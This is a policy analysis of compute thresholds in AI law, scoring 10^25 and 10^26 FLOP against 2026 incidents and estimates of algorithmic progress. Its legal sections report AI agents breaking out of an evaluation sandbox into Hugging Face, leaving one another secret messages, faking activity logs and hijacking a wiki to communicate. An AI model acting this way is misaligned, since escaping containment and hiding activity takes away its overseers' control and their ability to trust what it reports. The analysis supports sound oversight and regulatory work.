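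The 10^25 threshold is easier to judge when scored by year. None of the 24 models that crossed it in 2023 and 2024 was a known hit, so every early crossing was a false alarm under an absolute definition of danger. The threshold did well under the EU's relative definition, because GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra were among the most advanced models of their time.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and no model has caused either. The hit rate therefore can't be calculated, because its denominator is zero, and every model above either threshold counts as a false alarm.

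The companies' own thresholds had mixed results on hacking. OpenAI had rated an earlier model High five months before the Hugging Face attack, which counts as a hit if GPT-5.6 Sol inherited the rating. Google had announced only a warning level. Anthropic had no hacking threshold, so its four models count as misses for its policy on hacking, although it had already strengthened safeguards on some products under its weapons threshold.

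### How much warning the lines gave

A compute threshold can also help by giving regulators time to prepare. The lead time is the number of months between the first model to cross the threshold and the first sign of danger, and it depends heavily on which sign the tester picks. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025.

| Sign of danger | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Months after Grok-3 |
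|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes precautions over weapons for Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 26 | 3 |
| First known unaided break-in, by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | 34 | 11 |
| OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber, as a precaution | February 2026 | 35 | 12 |
| Hugging Face attack | July 2026 | 40 | 17 |
| Anthropic declares outright that Mythos 5.1 can help with known weapons | September 2026 | 42 | 19 |

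Lawmakers needed more than twenty-six months. The EU's duties for these models began in August 2025, three months after Opus 4 came out, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same month as the first known break-in.

A long lead time doesn't by itself make a threshold good, since a threshold of 10^24 would have given an even longer one with many more false alarms. The lead time for 10^26 may also be partly a coincidence of dates, because xAI built Grok-3 while Anthropic built Opus 4.6, which may never have passed 10^26. If it didn't, regulators would have had 11 months' notice that somebody was training very large models, but no notice about the model that broke in.

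### Why California did not require a report

A law can cover the right model without requiring its developer to report a particular incident. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but California says OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. Accounts differ on why.

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He could have meant the 10^26 threshold, the amount of harm or the definition of an incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was equally ambiguous at the hearing, saying it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's "thresholds" when the law passed.

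Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the compute threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the lack of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the most careful account, comparing the event with each clause of the law.

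If both models used less than 10^26 operations of compute, the law did not apply to them and no other condition matters. But OpenAI has published no figure, and McCandlish works for a competitor. David Sacks's estimate of about 10^27 for leading models is evidence against this explanation, so it is possible but unproven.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The break-in caused none of these, so it doesn't qualify as any of those three kinds, regardless of the models' compute.

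**Evaluation.** The fourth kind is deception by a model against its developer. It excludes evaluations only if they were "designed to elicit this behavior", so KQED's description is too broad. ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not whether a model will deceive its developer, so Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this condition.

**Deception.** In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence that they did is now stronger. According to Mission Local's summary of the investigation METR and Redwood published in late August, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Snow had given the state's answer 16 days before OpenAI published its full account.

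**Catastrophic risk.** The deception must also happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because stolen data and rebuilt servers fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Someone could argue that agents able to take over a company's systems in a weekend do demonstrate such a risk, but nearly every improvement in capability increases catastrophic risk a little.

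The definition of an incident is therefore the best-supported explanation. Three clauses did not cover the event because it caused no serious harm, and the deception clause probably did not cover it because of the catastrophic-risk condition. This fits what a spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, which was that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security problem.

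OpenAI's own proposal is further, though weak, evidence. The company knows how much compute it used and did not ask California for a lower compute threshold, but it might have had other reasons not to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The state's November report also recommends broader incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

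The right fix to the law depends on why this event was not reportable. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have made it reportable if the two models were already above 10^26. If they were below 10^26, a broader definition would have helped only if the threshold were also lowered.

A mandatory report might not have told the public much. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and announced the incident on 21 July, before a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Those laws would not have forced OpenAI to explain how strong its sandbox was or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

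California has since sued OpenAI on grounds that do not depend on whether the break-in was a reportable incident. It filed the suit on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

### The same event under the other laws

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill's text partly supports this. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own in ways no user requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Developers would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the Attorney General.

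This definition requires neither deception nor actual harm, and both examples fit what happened. A developer could still have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had demonstrably increased. Wiener's claim also holds only if at least one of the models used more than 10^26 operations and its training compute cost more than $100 million. OpenAI has not published either figure. If the compute was lower, SB 1047 would not have covered the event, just as McCandlish says the current rules did not.

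New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 were not yet in force. According to Arnold and Llerena, both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so the result under either law would have been the same. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) describes an earlier version of the New York law that also banned the deployment of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban probably would not have applied to an internal test.

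President Biden's executive order imposed reporting duties, but they would not have required an incident report even if the order had remained in force.

Both models were very likely above 10^25 FLOP, so compute was probably not the obstacle in Europe. Article 55 requires a provider to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, though future ones may not be, and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

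The German think tank cep disagrees. Its paper *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* cites Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and treats the incident as an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. That description fits the research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which became a public product. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the case for a duty to report is stronger, even though that model accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

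The Commission has not settled the question. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

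OpenAI's reporting of other incidents has not clarified the rule. In spring 2026 its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the company reported the incident, but that the legal basis is unclear. OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

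| Law | In force in July 2026? | Covered? | Deciding condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No; vetoed | Probably, if the models met the compute and cost conditions | Unpublished compute and cost |
| SB 53 | Yes | No, according to the state | Definition of an incident; possibly also compute |
| RAISE Act | No; from January 2027 | Probably not | Same definition as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No; from January 2027 | Probably not | Same definition as SB 53 |
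| EU AI Act | Yes, but without fines until August | Disputed | Whether an internal test counts, and how serious an incident must be |

Data protection law has no compute threshold. In Britain and the EU, a personal data breach can occur without a human attacker, as HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains. Because data protection law depends only on what happened to the data, it can apply to incidents that newer laws on dangerous models don't cover, provided that the stolen files include personal information.

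### Whether safeguards explain the quiet record

Supporters of a threshold can explain its false alarms by saying that it prompted companies to add safeguards, which prevented the harm. If this is true, models should do more damage when their safeguards are off.

The hacking record fits that pattern. At least six of the eight models that broke in were running with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic found that its product filters would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. But companies often switch off the filters in the same tests where they tell a model to hack, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. A better method is to run the same model on the same task with and without protections, as OpenAI did when it found that ChatGPT's instructions and software could cut attacks by more than a factor of 100.

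Safeguards are a less convincing explanation for the absence of a catastrophe. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR agreed as a best guess, but credited the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on evidence Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

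If METR is right, most of the false alarms in the catastrophe column were correctly classified, at least for this danger, because the models that crossed the threshold could not have caused a disaster on their own. That is reassuring about past models but much less so about the next few, which may be more capable. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review covers one company and one danger. It does not test whether filters have stopped people from using Claude to plan a biological attack, where safeguards could still matter a great deal. Even if the filters have helped, little of that benefit would be due to the compute thresholds, because Anthropic added its strongest filters in response to its own capability threshold.

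In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, according to the legal site Lawfare. A model available for only a few weeks had little chance to do harm, so the tester should record how many months each model was publicly available and compare harm per month.

### Other faults in the score

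The eight dangerous models come from only four companies, and their break-ins are not independent. Six are in the table because of tests that the contractor Irregular built. Without those tests, the table would keep only OpenAI's two models and Mythos 5, which also took unauthorized actions in the British government's test. The share of dangerous models among those above 10^25 would fall from about half to 18–20%, although no model's abilities had changed. A tester can reveal this weakness by removing one company or contractor at a time and recalculating. Laplace's rule of succession, which corrects for small samples by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, lowers the hit rate for 10^25 only from 100% to 90%, because it assumes that the cases are independent.

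Unreleased models distort the counts in another way. Two of the eight were internal research models, which do not appear on public lists like Epoch AI's. If the tester divides incidents by the number of released models, the result includes internal models that did something dangerous but omits those that did not. The tester should either exclude internal models from both numbers or ask the companies how many they have trained.

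Some dangerous behavior is also discovered late. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of its records missed the break-in, and the company still hadn't found it when it reported three other incidents in July. Anyone scoring the thresholds in June would have marked the model harmless and dated the first unaided break-in at least four months too late. Every score should carry a date, and a tester who repeats the scoring later should list which models have changed category.

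Companies can also change the result by rewriting a threshold. Opus 4.6 almost certainly crossed Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold, so under the old wording the lead time from GPT-4 to a crossing on autonomy or automated research is at most 35 months. Anthropic still says that no model has crossed the later version, so under that wording the lead time is still growing.

The most serious fault is that compute and time are almost impossible to separate in this sample. The eight models that broke in all date from 2026, and the ten that did not all came out by May 2025. A rule that flagged every 2026 model, whatever its size, would have eight hits and no false alarms in the table, better than either compute threshold. The newer models probably had more training compute on average, but they also had better algorithms, more training as agents and more chances to attack something. Measuring the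 effect of compute itself would require giving the same hacking tests to models from the same year on both sides of a compute threshold.

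## Measuring how algorithmic progress wears a fixed line down

A compute threshold written into law stays fixed, but every month better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach the performance legislators meant to cover.

### The halving-time formula

Suppose that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a fixed level of performance every h months. If that performance takes C0 operations today, then after t months it takes

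C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

The requirement falls to half of C0 after one halving time and to a quarter after two. Researchers often express this rate as a yearly factor, which is 2^(12/h) for a halving time of h months. With a halving time of eight months, the requirement shrinks about 2.8-fold each year.

President Biden signed the executive order at the end of October 2023, 37 months before December 2026. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months (h = 8), it has shrunk since then by a factor of 2^(37/8), or about 25. Performance that took 10^26 operations then would take about 4 × 10^24 now, which is less than half the European threshold and close to what DeepSeek-V3 used.

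| Halving time | Reduction over 37 months | Compute needed in December 2026 | When the requirement reaches 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 169-fold | 6 × 10^23 | March 2025 |
| 8 months | 25-fold | 4 × 10^24 | January 2026 |
| 14 months | 6-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | September 2027 |

A tenfold reduction takes 3.32 halving times, which gives the dates in the last column. Because the halving time h is in the exponent, a less than threefold uncertainty in h becomes a 27-fold uncertainty in the answer after three years, and it keeps growing.

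The formula also works in reverse. At h = 8, a run of 10^26 operations today is equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^27 operations with the methods of October 2023. That larger number is the run's effective compute.

### Where the eight months comes from

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They then fitted a scaling law of this form:

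L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The other letters are constants. To account for algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a billion parameters in 2023 reduce the error more than a billion did in 2013. The fit shows how fast those factors must have grown to explain the falling errors.

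Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up. If T_N and T_D are the times in which better methods double the effective parameters and the effective data, effective compute doubles in

T_C = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

For instance, doubling times of 24 months for parameters and 12 for data would give 8 months for compute. The actual estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3.

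The method assumes that progress depends only on the date, with every developer having equally good algorithms and data at any given time. Anson Ho, the first author, later called this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and reported a criticism from researcher Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data widened the range to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, or halving times of roughly 20 months and two months. The data end in 2023, so applying the result to the executive order's threshold is entirely extrapolation.

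### Faster and slower estimates

Text prediction is a narrow test, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale. They modelled capability as k × log(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps when methods stay the same, and b rises as methods improve. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share data and algorithms, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

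That result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20. Including the statistical error, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, a sign that each trend line was fitted to few models.

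Scher measured catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can repeat something once a leader has done it. Followers can copy published methods or train on a leader's outputs, so catch-up may well be faster than progress at the frontier. Catch-up is also the more relevant rate for a regulator who wants to know how soon a dangerous ability will be available below the threshold. But the highest figure gives implausible results when the formula is run for three years. At 60-fold a year, performance that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would now take 3 × 10^20, about a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

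In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic of the method made a forecast that testers can now check: by 29 September 2026, some model would score 65 on the index after training on about 3 × 10^23 operations, with an 80% range of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training on 3.8 × 10^24. Scher also thought the forecast quite likely to come true. Although the two had argued at length about the method, they expected almost the same reduction in training compute, about 13-fold in a year.

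Other estimates are much lower. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four earlier estimates into a rate equivalent to a halving time of nine months, but gives half the weight to the cost of running models rather than training them.

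| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Halving time | 10^26 of October 2023 now takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2 × 10^25 |
| Tadepalli | Running and training, pooled | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 6 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, text prediction | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 5 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 4 × 10^23 |
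| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 8 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, all training | 16-fold | 3 months | 2 × 10^22 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. The lowest figure leaves out better data, and the 2024 study leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. A regulator cares about the total effect, so the broader estimates are more relevant, though they are also the noisiest. Eight months is therefore probably too long a halving time for the period since 2023, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

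Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three halving times: about eight months from the 2024 study of pre-training, about six from a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about seven and a half from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the falling cost of running open models. These are three different quantities, so their similarity does little to confirm any of them.

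Better estimates for 2026 will be hard to get. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 AI systems and found no training-compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026.

### Gains that grow with scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by trying to account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012–2023. They took a small modern model, swapped out one improvement at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two individually, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten.

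The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but the measured one was 7.9.

Two changes behaved differently. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The other was a 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, to the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

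The LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 operations, so the conclusion about runs of around 10^23 is a long extrapolation. If it is even roughly right, algorithmic progress wears down a fixed threshold unevenly. Large runs benefit most, so the compute needed for a given capability could fall quickly from 10^26 operations towards 10^25 and much more slowly below that. A university group with 10^22 operations would gain far less than the formula predicts.

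It also makes the eight-month figure a less reliable guide to the years after 2023. Researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and both changes were in use before Biden signed the order, so neither can lower the requirement again. Further progress at the old rate needed new sources of improvement. Epoch AI thinks better training data has been a large one, and notes that leading companies spend billions of dollars on it.

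A limit on compute would not stop people from inventing better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Researchers with eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. The estimates leave out failed experiments and the compute needed to confirm that an idea still works in a very large model, so the real requirement was higher.

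### From benchmark scores to danger

The biggest assumption in the worked example is that benchmark performance tracks dangerous ability. None of the estimates above measures hacking or help with weapons. The 2024 study measures how well models predict encyclopedia articles, and a threefold drop in the compute needed for that may not mean the same drop in the compute needed to break into a network.

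The error could go either way. A developer that trains a model specifically to find software flaws, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, may reduce the compute needed for hacking much faster than the compute needed for general knowledge. Help with laboratory work may improve more slowly than written biology tests suggest, as it did in the trial with novices. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

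The starting point is also hypothetical, because no known model had used 10^26 operations by October 2023. The formula implies that matching such a model's performance now takes much less compute, but it doesn't show whether that performance would have been dangerous.

A more direct test than general benchmarks would be to choose one dangerous task, such as taking over the simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute uses, and record each year the smallest training run that produced a model able to do it. This would show how long it takes for the training compute needed to halve for an ability the law is about.

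### Gains that training compute barely records

Some improvements add little or nothing to a model's training compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures them by their "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute the original model would have needed to improve as much on a given benchmark. A gain of 5 would let a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, under the European threshold, match one trained with 4 × 10^25 on that benchmark, though not necessarily on other tasks.

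According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of 16 such methods found that they generally used less than 1% of the original training compute and improved results about as much as five times as much pre-training would. Epoch AI estimates that most individual methods are equivalent to 5 to 30 times as much pre-training.

The laws do count post-training, the further training after the main run, but it can improve a model much more than using the same compute for pre-training would. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, GPT-5 still scored 2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. At their average value of k, achieving that gain with compute alone would have taken a run about 28 times as large. Better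 pre-training and longer thinking when the model is used also contributed to the gain.

Extra computation at the time of use can improve a model's performance without adding to its training total. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 41 on Scher's index when it answered directly and 50 when it reasoned at length first. A developer has to train a model to use the extra time well, but *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this training can take very little compute. The main limit is the plateau that many techniques reach. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that, because of this plateau, a model of GPT-4's level might make little use of 100,000 times its normal computation.

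The gain from a tool is harder to express as a compute equivalent, because tools often help with just one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. When other researchers combined it with Wu's method, a conventional theorem-proving algorithm, the combination solved 27, more than the average human gold medallist. A law that counts training operations would treat the two systems as the same model.

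Distillation has produced some of the largest reductions in compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the compute. But a distilled model gets its ability from a larger one and normally can't go beyond it. A threshold that misses the distilled model can still cover the larger one, which gives a regulator some notice that similar models needing less compute are coming.

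Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total because they overlap, as the pre-training improvements did. The 10-fold and 16-fold estimates already include several of them, so a tester who starts from either estimate shouldn't count those gains again.

### A line that fails in two directions

Training runs are also getting larger as algorithms become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same growth until 2030 would allow training runs roughly 3,000 times larger than today's.

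To see what the two trends do to a fixed threshold of 10^26, suppose that the largest run starts at GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 operations and grows fivefold a year, while the halving time is eight months:

| Years after the threshold is set | Compute for the performance that first took 10^26 | Largest run | A run one-tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
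| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 |

By the third year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute has crossed the threshold, although its model is far behind the frontier. Any efficient developer with between 4.4 × 10^24 and 10^26 operations can also match the performance that worried the regulator while staying below the threshold. Epoch AI expects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2030 if current trends continue.

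Two real models show both errors at the European threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the line, and scored below 30 on Scher's index. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came out 14 months later, used a tenth as much compute, and scored 65.9. The law presumes that only the weaker model carries systemic risk. This pair is more extreme than most, because part of the difference comes from longer reasoning when the model is used, and commenters on Scher's post described Llama 3.1 405B as inefficient even for its date.

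In the third year of the example, the smaller company's model is a false alarm under the EU's relative definition of danger but a hit under an absolute one. The efficient models below the line are misses under the absolute definition, regardless of how capable the leading models are.

### Hooker's and Ball's objections

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made the fullest early critique of compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too fast for any fixed threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Some small models had overtaken much larger ones; Llama-3 8B, for example, beat the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. A new architecture could change the relationship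 between compute and risk again and make an existing threshold irrelevant.

Hooker also objected that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26, so even a correct threshold would be correct by luck. The laws count the compute of one model at a time, but real products often combine several models with search and other tools.

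The comparisons of model size overstate the difference in training compute. Llama-3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula, training took 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, a gap of only about fivefold. Llama-3 8B is still a clear case of a smaller run beating a larger one. Hooker's broader prediction has held up well, since the efficiency gains and the growth of inference have both continued.

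In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, policy writer Dean Ball argued that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. Banks, by contrast, generally want to grow even though American law subjects larger ones to closer supervision. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under export controls economize on compute because they have little of it, while the largest companies do so because saving a small percentage is worth millions of dollars.

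Ball thought this left regulators with two bad options. If they raised the threshold to follow the frontier, it would cover only a few large companies that already tested their models, and smaller developers would soon reach the same abilities with less compute than the threshold. If they left it unchanged, it would eventually cover much of the industry. Ball would still have allowed reporting requirements at the frontier, so the objection is mainly to using compute to trigger heavier regulation.

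Companies probably have little incentive to stay below the line when the duties are light. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a 20% saving is worth $14 million, likely far more than the cost of filing a report. A company would want that saving with or without a law. Heavier duties, like those in SB 1047, would give it a stronger reason to stay below the line.

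In the passage that backslashN quotes, Anthropic also disclosed that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. If developers were avoiding the threshold on purpose, many models should fall just below it, so this looks more like an ordinary effort to save compute than an attempt to stay just under a legal limit.

### Whether the strongest models still use the most compute

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that better algorithms help every developer, and that among developers with the same algorithms, those with more compute will still build more capable models. The most capable models should therefore continue to come from the largest runs. The scale-dependent gains support this argument, because they are largest for developers with the most compute.

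The 2025 models are a fairly hard test of the reply. The scores below come from Ho, Denain and colleagues, and the compute figures come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | More than GPT-5 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | About 10^26 | 2.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.22 |

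The figure for GPT-5 follows from Epoch AI's statement that the model used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4. This also implies that GPT-4.5 used more than the 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's older estimate.

The five models form ten pairs. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is too uncertain to rank it against either OpenAI model, which leaves eight pairs. The model with more compute scored higher in five of the eight, where chance would give four on average. Two of the three exceptions involve GPT-4.5, the only one of the five models that did not reason at length before answering. Without GPT-4.5, the model with more compute scored higher in four of the five remaining pairs.

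Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also found that evaluators did not judge Grok 4 much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. Some people suspected that xAI lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

The capability scale helps explain why compute ranks these models so poorly. With k at 0.168, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. Leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year from all causes, so a tenfold advantage in compute equals roughly eight months of general progress. Among models released within a year of each other, better methods can easily outweigh a difference of that size. They are much less likely to outweigh a thousandfold difference. All five models in the table were above the European threshold.

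For 2026, the test has capability scores but mostly lacks compute figures. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capability index with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. The developers have not published how much compute these models used. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* offers an outside guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 for the year's largest runs and names Mythos 5 as the probable example, which would support the reply. McCandlish's statement that some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 weakens the reply, at least for the American threshold.

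A threshold meant to catch a particular danger would have to catch every model capable of it, including those well behind the leader, even if the best model always came from the largest training run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 did this without holding the record on Epoch AI's index.

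## Designing a threshold that lasts

A fixed compute threshold goes wrong in two directions as it ages, so lawmakers have looked for ways to keep it current. They can change the number, measure something other than compute, or impose duties only after something has gone wrong.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests comparing such rules by how early a developer can tell that the rule applies to it, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result. Outside checks matter because an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many apparently decided that it didn't.

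Drafters can also back-test a rule, which means applying it to models that already exist. The back-tests below use the same 18 models as the earlier scores. Eight of them broke into outside systems in 2026 without a person directing the attack, and the other ten are older models with no known break-in. The back-tests also rely on the earlier assumption that all eight models that broke in used more than 10^25 operations.

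### A number that falls on a schedule

Under this rule, a model counts if its training compute exceeds a number that starts at 10^26 operations in October 2023 and halves every eight months. After t months the threshold is

L(t) = 10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

| Model | Released | Threshold at the end of that month | Training compute | Above it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | None yet | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
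| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | September 2024 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
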